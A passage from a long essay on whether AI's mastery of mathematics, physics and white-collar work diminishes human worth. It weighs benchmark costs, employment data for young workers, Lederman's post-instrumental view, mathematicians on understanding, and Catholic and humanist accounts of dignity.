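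Finally, a person can lose pay and status without losing self-respect. Mond grants that people still enjoy chess, even though machines dominate it, and expects them to keep practicing skills for their own sake.

People can also feel this distress before their pay changes. Scott Aaronson and Hugo Duminil-Copin have described theirs as a loss of being needed and the destruction of a field, and neither was complaining about a salary. Among cancer specialists who worked with AI, Ehsan and colleagues found a fear of becoming interchangeable parts of a process, which they call identity commoditization. The commodity view can explain these cases only if people can stop valuing their own ability as soon as others can get it cheaply. This is plausible in mathematics, where, according to David Bessis, theorems serve as a currency, but it makes pay much less important than Mond's argument suggests.

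### What a physicist's calculation is worth

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who were asked for problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and ordinary software, got 49 right. Running it on all 50 cost $116.28, or about $2.33 a problem.

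Suppose the expert earns $400 a day. For a problem that takes a full day, the expert costs about 170 times as much as the machine, and would still cost more than 130 times as much if the machine's price were $3. For a half-day problem, the ratio is about 86 to 1. One physicist needed about a day for a problem adapted from a paper he had helped to write, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other qualified experts would have needed several days. At three days, the ratio is more than 500 to 1.

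People don't have much reason to keep paying $400 for such a calculation alone, so a physicist who made a living selling them would need something else to sell. Physicists couldn't count on being more accurate either, because in several cases where Astra's answer differed from the expert's, the expert found a subtle mistake in the original solution and Astra was right. Astra also solved 46 of the problems without web access, and Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Timcke's complaint about detached knowledge fits this case well, since physicists published their methods and OpenAI now sells the use of them for a couple of dollars a problem.

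The physicist's work as a whole gets cheaper by much less than a factor of 170, because calculation is only part of the job. Suppose that calculations take up two days of a five-day week, and that the rest goes on choosing questions, turning them into something calculable, and discussing and writing up the results. The week costs the employer $2,000. If an agent does the two calculations, the same work takes the physicist three days and costs about $1,205, a saving of 40%. The employer could then keep three physicists out of every five, or keep all five and get two-thirds more physics, depending on how much more physics anyone wants to pay for. If the physicist also spends a quarter of a day checking each answer, a calculation costs about $102 instead of $2.33, which is about a quarter of what it cost before the agent, rather than a 170th.

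Chandra and colleagues chose what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher uses known techniques to extend a known result. This was already the most standardised part of the physicist's skill, and so the part most like a commodity. The team thinks people are still needed to decide which questions are interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find dull, and they were also poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the original proved too hard. The team admits it can't quantify these impressions.

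Students have more to lose than senior physicists. Supervisors used to give beginners problems like some of these, which taught them the techniques and gave them an original result. Chandra and colleagues now think this is inappropriate unless everyone understands that the student is doing the problem purely as an exercise. A senior physicist who hands the calculations to an agent keeps the more interesting tasks, but those calculations may have been most of a beginner's work.

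### Young workers and experienced workers

Payroll records suggest a similar split between beginners and established workers in the wider economy. Mond relies on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, revised 12 August 2026) use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six workers in the United States (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, and followed employment by age from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until June 2026.

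Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left the exposed occupations with about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

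Some details support Mond. The decline in young workers' employment is mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the summary that accompanied the revision, reports that young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It also reports that experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. Codified knowledge is more like a commodity, since it is much the same whoever holds it.

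Other details fit Mond's account badly. Employers have mostly cut hiring instead of dismissing people, and base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has not yet been affected. If intelligence in general has become a commodity, experienced workers should be losing leverage too, but the data don't show that so far. Mond replies that the study's title mentions canaries because entry-level workers are affected first. That forecast may prove right, but the widening gap among the young is not itself evidence that older workers will follow. Tacit skills seem unlikely to last indefinitely, though, if fewer young people get the practice needed to acquire them.

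Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they leave out technology firms and allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Findings from other studies are mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment. But Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found employment rising in sectors more exposed to AI. AI has probably made it harder for young Americans to enter some white-collar occupations, but the claim that skilled people in general have become interchangeable goes well beyond the evidence. None of these studies measured how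 anyone felt.

### Whether a price can measure a person

An obvious objection to this view is that a market price doesn't measure a person's worth. Prices reflect scarcity and demand, so water can be cheap and still be important. On this objection, a programmer who feels worthless because code has become cheap has confused the price of their work with their own value. Wheat is one of the most interchangeable products sold, yet farmers can still take pride in growing it.

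The objection is right about what a price means, but defenders of the view can reply that recognition and self-respect follow paid work in practice. *How to avoid your white collar turning blue* lists what office workers have come to expect besides a salary: autonomy, a say in decisions, flexible hours and a title that keeps improving. People tend to regard these as moral principles, but the essay calls them "a form of compensation for the scarcity of cognitive labor" and says white-collar work carries a "personhood premium". If that is correct, employers can withdraw these signs of respect once thinking is no longer scarce, and workers are likely to take this as a judgment on themselves even if nobody intended one.

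In *The New Scarcity*, the newsletter writer Gallagher recalls growing up among factory closures, unemployment, addiction and hollowed-out communities. Knowledge workers, most of whom paid little attention at the time, now face the same question of what happens to them when a machine is better at their job. The factory workers' wages had never measured their worth either, and being told so probably wouldn't have helped much. But they lost their income and communities along with any recognition the work had brought, so Gallagher's memories can't show how much of their suffering came from losing that recognition.

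The reply also allows that people could find recognition elsewhere. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that people are hard-wired to care about what other people think and do, and don't care very much about machines. He suggested that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would see many modern jobs as games people play to entertain themselves, yet people now take those jobs seriously. Friends and neighbours may well still admire a good cook or a good chess player whatever machines can do. But employers hire more out of need than admiration, and a young person who never gets a first job misses the pay, the training and the colleagues who might have told her she was good at something.

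## The view that the value lies in understanding, service and play

For two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, had a fit of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone might soon lose their job. His essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, published on Scott Aaronson's blog in 2025, explains how he decided that the dread wasn't a reliable sign that human life was about to suffer an irreparable loss. He now thinks that a world where human work isn't needed could be much better than ours, and that he is grieving for his own way of life.

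### Explorers and penicillin

Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. His heroes were Roald Amundsen, who reached the South Pole with skis and dogs in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, whose motor sledges failed and who got there a month later and died on the way back. By 1926 skis and dogs were outdated, and Amundsen himself flew over the North Pole in an airship.

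Lederman fears that people will run out of ideas to discover, as they ran out of unexplored places. Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen, and worthwhile discoveries are scarce for the same reason. If machines make the discoveries that remain, people can no longer live lives of discovery. If discovery is valuable in its own right, humankind will have permanently lost something of value. Kirwin Hampshire reaches much the same conclusion by appealing to the sacred.

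Lederman uses a thought experiment about penicillin to reject the idea that discovery is valuable in its own right. Alexander Fleming's discovery saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had been any worse, because he relieved great suffering and the alien didn't. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

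Unlike the alien, AI shares what it finds. If a machine would have published penicillin in the same week as Fleming, the patients would have recovered with or without him, and his work would have made almost no difference to them. He still seems to have saved them, just as a lifeguard who pulls a swimmer out of the sea has saved her even if a colleague was one stroke behind. But people have little reason to train as lifeguards if a faster colleague will always be on duty. So when a machine would produce the same benefit anyway, the consequences no longer justify human effort to produce it. They can still justify effort for the sake of joy and understanding, since nobody can have those for someone else.

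### Service and the world without needed work

Lederman thinks that service, meaning work that meets other people's important needs, is good in itself in a way that being first is not, so he takes its possible disappearance more seriously. He calls a world in which machines meet all our important needs "post-instrumental", and finds the worry about it already in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* In the play, a factory manager promises that robots will free everyone from poverty and drudgery, and his engineer answers that there was something good in service. Lederman uses the term "hardline pessimists" for people who believe that nothing in such a world could make up for the loss of needed work.

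One of Lederman's replies is that most work is bad. He quotes the Irish lawyer and philosopher John Danaher, who argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten the day when it no longer needs humans. Lederman also points to Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" appealed to overworked young people across China, and to the online forum r/antiwork, which became very popular that year.

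These examples are weaker than Lederman suggests. Luo had searched at length for a job that would leave him time for himself, and gave up only when he couldn't find one. The forum supported strikers at Kellogg's. People who act like this may want better jobs, and they may still like being needed. Danaher's claim is also about most people, so it could be true even if the end of work would be a disaster for the minority who love their work, which includes nearly everyone who has written about the subject.

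Lederman's moral reply is better. He asks what narcissism could be stranger than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. A doctor who hoped that a disease would survive so that she could go on curing it would have her priorities badly wrong. But a doctor can be glad that the disease has gone and still not know what to do with her days. Lederman's reply is about what she should wish for, so it leaves open whether she will live well afterwards.

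Lederman suggests filling those days with love, friendship, art made by machines and what he calls artificial projects. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and Lederman extends the idea to learning a piano piece or running a marathon. People now make a version of Scott's journey as a hobby, flying to Antarctica to ski the last degree of latitude to the Pole. Lederman adds the task of forming one's own character and tastes, which he thinks no machine can take over.

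Some people doubt that this would be enough. Jason Polak, a commenter on the essay, called it a sheltered view and said that most people can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman answered that academics are probably worse than others at living for their hobbies, because they love their jobs so much. Another commenter, Hyman Rosen, who had been retired for more than four years, said he was happy with films, books and video games and didn't look for meaning at all. Retirement is the closest most people will come to testing this, but retired people can usually look back on decades in which somebody needed them.

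Service may also partly survive as a source of value. Lederman discusses a suggestion from Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that loving parents might give up raising their own children, because a robot would never lose its patience and it would be selfish to get in its way. Lederman is unsure, because much of the work of care meets small needs, and the value of helping one another could outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better. This is plausible wherever the person receiving help cares who gives it. A child may prefer her father's clumsy reading of a bedtime story to a perfect one, whereas a patient with a dangerous infection mostly wants the right drug. The argument offers less comfort the more a skill is valued for its results, as proving theorems and writing software mostly are.

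### Grief for something that is better gone

If the new world would be better, Lederman needs to explain why he is still so sad about it. He considers William Shanks, who calculated π by hand to 707 digits in 1873 but made a mistake at the 527th, so almost 200 of them were wrong. Shanks then spent years on a table of reciprocals that a machine in the 1940s could have produced in a day. Lederman feels sorry for Shanks, but doesn't mourn calculation by hand.

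Lederman finds a closer parallel in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and a name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Young people drive up too fast to name the places, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people grieve for all this, yet they don't wish to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. So grief can be reasonable even when the change is for the better. Lederman can therefore agree with Hampshire that mourning is fitting and still deny that humankind will be worse off. Replying to another reader, he said he had hoped to show that people's dislike of the best-case future comes from personal grief.

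The argument doesn't rid Lederman of his fits of dread, which he says at the end "are here to stay". His training taught him to produce knowledge and to believe that the prize goes to whoever is first, so he expects to get little comfort from learning what machines have already found out. He also shares the fear of Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Lederman understands enough of other people's work to feel part of a joint effort. He would lose this feeling if he couldn't follow the great projects of the day, and neither marathons nor friendship would bring it back.

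### The people in between

Optimists often make a historical comparison. Dario Amodei, in a passage Lederman quotes, suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and imagined our well-fed society to have no purpose. We don't see our lives that way, so perhaps we should distrust our forecasts about a world without work.

The comparison is a fair warning against such forecasts, but it is weak evidence that all will be well. People who gave up hunting for farming still had to feed their families, and nobody told them that their labour was unnecessary. The comparison also relies on the opinion of distant descendants who grew up with the new life, and nobody knows how the last hunters felt. Lucas Scripter similarly argues in a 2026 paper that those who say meaning can be found elsewhere neglect the people living through the transition.

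Lederman partly accepts this view. He expects the next generation to know how to live in a post-instrumental world, but doubts that he could adapt, because intellectual arguments do little to change habits formed over years. He also worries about the speed of the change. His parents-in-law had a lifetime to get used to the washing machine and other new appliances, while Amodei thinks AI might compress a century of progress into a decade or less. Even if humankind can bear the loss over three generations, it could ruin the later years of someone who is 50 now.

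### Theorems as a currency

Mathematicians who share Lederman's general outlook often go further and say that people are mourning the wrong thing. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the idea that machines will replace mathematicians rests on a mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. William Thurston (1994) was already questioning the assumption that progress in mathematics consists of proving theorems, and preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Mathematicians therefore did not come up with this view only after AI began proving theorems, as critics suspect.

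In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) uses his own career to explain why the profession gave jobs and prizes for theorems. Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, thinks his best published idea was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. Once he had the right definitions, the theorems followed almost by themselves. His reputation came from a later paper, in which he used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem. He calls the David who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

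Mathematicians can argue endlessly about the worth of a definition, but a proof is either right or wrong. A person who proved a hard conjecture had almost certainly come up with a new idea on the way, so rewarding theorems was a way to reward understanding. The system was also fairly resistant to favouritism. AI broke it by producing proofs that don't come with ideas other people can use.

In one case, giving credit for being first discouraged work that would have helped people understand a result. Early in 2026 a start-up, Math Inc, released a computer-checked version of the work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions that had won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal. It ran to 200,000 lines that nobody could easily reuse, and it angered volunteers who had spent years on their own version. The hard work of making the material general and readable remained, but the start-up had taken the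 credit for being first, and Bessis says there was no social reward left for doing that work.

In April he predicted worse, imagining a company that spent billions of dollars on a two-million-line computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he didn't expect that exact scenario. On 18 November he lectured on the essay to a packed room at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and two days later Levent Alpöge announced his 17-million-line proof. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, published the following Monday, Bessis (2026) still doesn't think the game is over, but says that something huge has ended and won't come back. He admits that the news isn't existential for him as it was for his audience, because he quit research more than 15 years ago.

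Bessis also offers evidence from his own career that understanding can matter more than originality. While working out his best idea, he realised that it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He regards this as the high point of his career because of the flash of meaning when the two ideas came together. However, he had done the work believing it was new, so we can't tell from his story whether he would have started if he had known.

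People who defend this view sometimes base it on things that machines supposedly can't do, such as posing good problems or building theories. Windows on Theory warns against that, and Baker expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive. The essay on obsolescence has a similar weakness when it describes the aim of mathematics as discovering significant truths, since machines may soon do that better than people too. The view is easier to defend if it concerns what happens in a person's mind, because an AI system that finds a proof for someone can't understand it for them.

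### Deciding what mathematics is for

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why mathematicians rarely had to state their goals. They wanted to solve problems, develop theories, train students, build a community and make beautiful things, and progress on one of these usually brought progress on the others, so they could use the number of solved problems as a measure of the rest. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI companies now aim directly at solving problems, so the other goals can fall behind.

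Tao's remark that people pose problems mainly for what the effort teaches follows from this. His example is a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes in his youth. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. Tao thinks that an author's apologies and unusually careful steps show readers where the difficulty is. A perfectly smooth proof written by AI might be easy to read but hard to learn from.

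On the day of the Navier-Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) said that good open problems are running out. New problems are easy to invent, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but hardly any would teach anyone anything. He compared mathematicians to people surrounded by an ocean but short of drinking water.

András Juhász of Oxford disagrees with at least the mood of this. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says that mathematicians, himself included, understandably fear for their jobs but often confuse this fear with the aim of research. He doesn't want to preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working. His view seems right when people go on to study and absorb a solution, but Tao's worry is the better guide if the solution goes unread and researchers gradually leave the subject. It is unclear how often each will happen, since most of the AI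 solutions are only weeks old.

Jeremy Avigad, who works on computer-aided reasoning, is more cheerful than most. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, calls it misguided to think of mathematicians as competing with AI, since drivers don't race against their cars and people on the phone don't try to out-shout it. He sees promise in a much wider range of tools than the chatbots in the headlines, including programs that detect patterns in mathematical data. He also points out that mathematicians have been through something like this before. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel was so disgusted by a new abstract textbook that he compared its author to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden, and he feared, wrongly, that mathematics would perish before the end of the century. The parallel is limited, though, because the people who upset Siegel were other mathematicians,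 who understood what they were doing and could teach it.

Avigad (2026) worries that scientists and engineers will take their questions to AI and stop relying on mathematics to understand their own work. In *The Future of Mathematics*, he nevertheless finds his colleagues' responses generally positive and encouraging in tone, which surprised the entrepreneurs he had been talking to.

Mark Braverman wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen instead of asking what will happen. Outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts when they start to praise understanding over proofs. Braverman answers that this is part of the job, because most theorems have no practical use and have only the importance that people give them. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he writes, nobody would blame the appraisers for marking down gold by dinner. This is a good defence of changing what mathematicians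 value, but it offers less to a mathematician who has spent 20 years learning to prove theorems. Braverman replies that those years taught judgment, which the next stage will require.

### Understanding without a salary

Matt Baker says the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding. He personally finds the new AI tools a delight, has used them to understand ideas that interest him, and would be thrilled if things stayed as they are now. He knows that students and researchers without permanent posts are in a different position, and he jokes that his own search for a bright side may be a coping mechanism.

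Understanding a theorem is worth as much to a person without a salary as to one with a salary, but pay affects how many people can reach that understanding. If it takes five years of full-time study, at 40 hours a week, to make sense of current research, someone with a different job and eight free hours a week would need 25 years. This would matter little in Lederman's post-instrumental world, because everyone would have the time. It matters a great deal in the years before then, when people still have to earn a living and may have lost the jobs that paid them to think.

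Universities and the public might go on paying for mathematical understanding. Baker notes that most universities employ so many mathematicians because so many undergraduates take mathematics classes, and he expects good teaching and clear explanation to count for more. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems used to earn. Braverman argues to the public that a society that relies on machines for most of its thinking needs plenty of mathematically trained people if humans are to stay in charge, and he says the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. His argument justifies paying for understanding because it is useful, so it would no longer hold if machines met every need. It could fail sooner if, as Avigad fears, other fields stop consulting mathematicians.

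In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt assumes that AI will soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics, and still thinks that human understanding can deepen. But he thinks the default is plausibly a gloomier future in which universities fail to adapt and human understanding stalls.

### Whether beginners can still get there

Tao, Baker, Bessis and Braverman all learned mathematics before AI could do it for them. A beginner today has to gain the same understanding while AI can supply the answers in seconds.

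The early signs from teaching are poor. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who says that far fewer students now come to office hours, and that they do extremely well on homework but much worse on exams. This is one teacher's impression, but it is what one would expect if students were handing in answers they hadn't worked out. Josephine Yu fears that AI is burning the ladders for the next generation.

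Research students, like beginners in physics, may also lose their traditional first problems. Bessis calls the undiscovered results that follow from combining published work "the Overhang", and thinks that most published research falls within it. Such research keeps a community of researchers in practice as well as adding to knowledge. AI systems are ideally placed to find these results first because they are trained on far more text than any person has read.

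Still, students can struggle usefully with problems that have already been solved, and AI can be a patient tutor to those who want to learn. Bessis hopes that young mathematicians will use AI to explore new areas at a pace that baffles their elders, as musicians did with samplers and sequencers. Tao would restrict AI quite tightly in training, since correct homework is not the goal. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to rely more on talks, oral examinations and discussion, where it is harder to do well without understanding.

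None of this gives people the motivation to work through a problem themselves. Avigad says that the people he talks to worry less about their jobs than about what it will feel like to do mathematics. They love getting lost in a problem in the shower or on the drive to work, and it is hard to find the will to struggle when ChatGPT can give the answer in seconds. The appeal to play offers one possible motive. A climber walks past the cable car because reaching the summit isn't the only reason to climb, and a student could refuse to use ChatGPT in the same spirit. But climbers climb for fun at the weekend. The student would have to refuse most evenings for years, while classmates who used ChatGPT handed in better homework.

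## The view that human worth never rested on intelligence

Harvey Lederman and the mathematicians who prize understanding look for value in what people do, while religious and humanist writers often look for it in what people are. They hold that someone who can't prove a theorem or follow an argument is worth exactly as much as someone who can, so a machine that can do both doesn't change anyone's worth. On this view, people who feel diminished were already making the mistake of measuring themselves and one another by cognitive ability, and AI has exposed it.

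### Catholic teaching on intelligence, dignity and work

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a teaching letter to the whole Church), on AI and the human person. He warns against "technological divinization" and urges readers to "safeguard the grandeur of humanity". He writes that large language models lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. On this view, intelligence involves feeling, other people and God as well as correct answers.

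The Vatican had set out much of the reasoning in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. The note borrows two terms from medieval philosophy: *ratio*, reasoning step by step, and *intellectus*, grasping a truth directly. A human being does both, with a body and among other people. AI researchers, by contrast, have usually called a system intelligent if its output matches what an intelligent person would produce. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the difference between *ratio* and *intellectus*, because every step is correct but nobody yet grasps why the result is true.

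The argument about dignity doesn't depend on that difference, however. It has three steps:

1. People have their worth because God created them in his image, and no achievement adds to it.
2. An unconscious patient, or an old person who has lost every skill, therefore keeps that worth in full.
3. If losing a skill oneself takes nothing away, a machine's gaining the skill can't take anything away either.

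The third step would hold however capable machines became, so the argument is sturdier than the hope that some ability will always be beyond AI, which people have had to revise several times in 2026 alone. The Church still considers intelligence important, and the note begins by calling it an essential part of how God made people in his image. On the Catholic account, the mistake is to rank people by a gift they all share.

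Catholic teaching on work is less consoling, because it holds that people who lose their work keep their worth but still lose something important. Leo XIV chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who defended industrial workers in an encyclical of 1891, and two days after his election he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. John Paul II argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that the value of work comes mainly from the person doing it and only secondarily from the product. On this view, a machine that makes a better product leaves the main value of a person's work intact, provided that the person still has the work. John Paul II also thought that people become more fully human by working. Pope Francis wrote in 2015 that work is "part of the meaning of life on this earth", and added that replacing human work with technology should not be the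 goal. A Catholic who accepts this can't easily welcome Lederman's world without needed work, even with a generous income for everyone.

### A category error

In *AI's Greatest Gift To Humanity*, Arianna Huffington, who founded The Huffington Post, makes a spiritual argument that isn't tied to one church. She praises the encyclical and says that its readers needn't be Catholic or even believe in God to see its importance. She calls it a "massive category error" (treating something as a kind of thing it isn't) to have defined ourselves more and more by our intelligence. She argues that knowledge has explained more and more of the universe since the Enlightenment, so people came to regard intelligence as their core attribute. Now that AI is overtaking them, she says, they can recover wisdom, generosity and the pursuit of what lies beyond reason. She draws on Plotinus, the third-century philosopher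 who ranked illumination above opinion and science, and on Aldous Huxley's claim that all the higher religions share a common core.

Huffington partly repeats the error she describes. She calls the ability to connect with the transcendent "our ultimate superpower" and says it is beyond AI's reach. This still bases human worth on an ability that people have and machines lack. Some people have little talent for contemplation, just as some have little for algebra, and her account would seem to give them less worth. She also says that AI has no inner life, a few paragraphs before agreeing that consciousness remains a mystery. The Catholic argument about dignity does not depend on either claim. Huffington also has a commercial interest, since she runs a company that sells behaviour-change technology, and her remedies include an AI coach that would nudge people towards prayer, friendship or silence.

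A more cautious humanist version comes from the Council on AI Ethics, a group of nineteen public thinkers. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, announced it in February 2026 because the White House had not created one. Its founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), opens with Hamlet's speech on man, "noble in reason" and yet a "quintessence of dust". The council asks whether reason or the capacity to love is more essential to us, and whether building machines that begin to surpass us should exalt or humble us. It thinks that ethics committees, most of which ask what to do about AI, should first ask "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?", and it expects a pluralistic society to arrive at several good answers. Non-believers can join this inquiry, but a person in distress may find it thin, because the council tries to ask better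 questions and, unlike the Church, doesn't offer an answer.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that calling AI "superhuman" implicitly erases what is most important about being human. OpenAI's charter illustrates the standard behind the word by defining artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sitting through the night with a frightened patient counts for little by that standard, though few people would call a nurse who does so a lesser human being than a good programmer.

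### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for 15 September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem. An unlikely alliance met there to argue that AI should remain under human control. The planned speakers included the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, two Hollywood actors, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). The institute is also behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters range from the Congress of Christian Leaders to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The declaration calls for protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding companies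 to account.

Most of the participants' objections were practical. Sanders and Bannon called for stronger oversight (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026), and the progressive congressman Greg Casar wanted to "End the AI Arms Race" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). Randi Weingarten, the president of a teachers' union, had told Curi beforehand that politicians must make safety as important as innovation. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone was worried about control more than about human significance. He said in Washington that day that incidents involving AI agents in cybersecurity tests had made him rethink how far AI should go, and that he was still working out the right approach (InfoVaticana, *«Todavía estoy tratando de descifrar cuál es el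 enfoque correcto»*, 2026).

The critic Becca Rothfeld found another kind of objection when she covered the event for The New Yorker. Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac on Rothfeld's article, describes people who feared what AI might diminish even if it worked as intended. They kept asking what education, creative work and human relationships are for. Rothfeld warned that people might spend the time AI saves them on more AI, which she called "a kind of Ponzi scheme that bottoms out in nothing". Saved time is valuable only for what people do with it, and if they keep using it to save more time, they never get to the things they wanted it for.

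This objection shows that the humanist position can lead to protest as easily as to consolation. Someone who believes human worth is secure can still think companies are treating people as if it weren't, and can demand laws to stop them. The campaigners at the Assembly were mostly trying to change what happens to people, and had much less to offer someone whose theorem a machine had just proved.

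### Dignity and felt purpose

Even if AI leaves human dignity untouched, it does not follow that people's sense of purpose should be untouched as well. Writers who argue that human worth never rested on intelligence tend to treat these two claims as one.

Suppose a composer firmly believes that God loves everyone equally. The studio that has commissioned her music for 30 years starts buying music from a software company instead. She might think that she is worth less than she used to be, and her belief gives her a good reason to reject that thought. She might also think that nobody needs the music she spent her life learning to write. That may be true, and her belief has no bearing on it.

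The Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) similarly distinguishes the dignity that every person has simply by existing, which nothing can remove, from existential dignity, which concerns whether people experience their lives as worth living. It observes that people who seem to lack nothing essential may still struggle to live with peace, joy and hope. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall made a related distinction between recognition respect, which we owe to every person, and appraisal respect, which we give to people who excel at something. A mathematician whom AI has surpassed is still owed full recognition respect but may get less of the appraisal respect that her profession depends on.

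This distinction separates Max Tegmark's distress from that of Scott Aaronson and Levent Alpöge. Tegmark asked whether AI would eclipse the abilities that gave him his sense of self-worth, which ties worth to ability in the way that the Church and Huffington think is mistaken. Aaronson did not make that mistake when he said that he will never again be needed to prove a theorem. Neither did Alpöge when he described the "loss of a principal guiding light", because he meant a purpose that ended when he achieved it. People who call the whole crisis a category error are probably right about distress like Tegmark's and wrong about distress like Aaronson's. Religious belief could even worsen the second kind, because a believer may have seen mathematics as her calling from God.

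Young people have a further difficulty. Rothfeld interviewed Owen Yingling, a philosophy student at the University of Chicago, who said that his parents delight in AI's abilities because they "have already become the person that they are". He said his own generation has not yet "become anyone" and sees AI as an existential threat. Yingling has the same dignity as his parents, but he doesn't yet have a life's work, people who rely on him or a settled idea of what he is good at, and he is asking how he will get them.

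Bihorac answers by recalling how she read in a library in Brčko, Bosnia, as a girl. Meeting larger minds there made more thinking possible, rather than sparing her the effort, and she believes that AI, which can reply when she objects, might do the same. She concedes that the girl in the library had already read, and that an agreeable answer can feel like understanding. This concession is most of Yingling's point. He accepts that AI may well enlarge people who bring something of their own to it, but worries about how people will acquire that in the first place.

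### Belief as a remedy

One objection is that people can't adopt a belief because it would be comforting. A mathematician who doesn't believe in God can see that the belief would help her and still not hold it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1970 that people can't just decide to believe something, because believing it means taking it to be true, and comfort is no evidence of truth. Pascal thought people could come to believe indirectly, and advised doubters to go to Mass and behave as believers until belief came. That may work over years for someone who already wants to believe, but it would be close to insulting to suggest it to an atheist in the week after a bereavement.

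A better reply is that many non-believers already think human worth does not depend on intelligence. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, has argued for decades against making a person's moral standing depend on cognitive capacities. Hardly anyone who knows someone with such disabilities well thinks they are worth less than a professor. A mathematician who would be appalled to hear someone rank her disabled brother below her should apply the same belief to herself and not rank herself below a machine.

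Kittay's position is controversial, and she developed it partly against Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, who hold that cognitive capacities affect a being's moral status. But even those who base dignity on reason needn't conclude that AI lowers it. Immanuel Kant based dignity on the capacity to reason about what to do and to choose one's own ends. He contrasted it with price, since anything that has a price can be replaced by something equivalent. On his account, people have dignity because they can reason at all, whether or not they reason better than somebody else, and a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would leave that capacity unchanged. The conclusion that AI doesn't lower human worth therefore requires only that worth never depended on how people's intelligence ranks, which is a weaker claim than that worth never rested on intelligence.

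### When discovery was the way to the sacred

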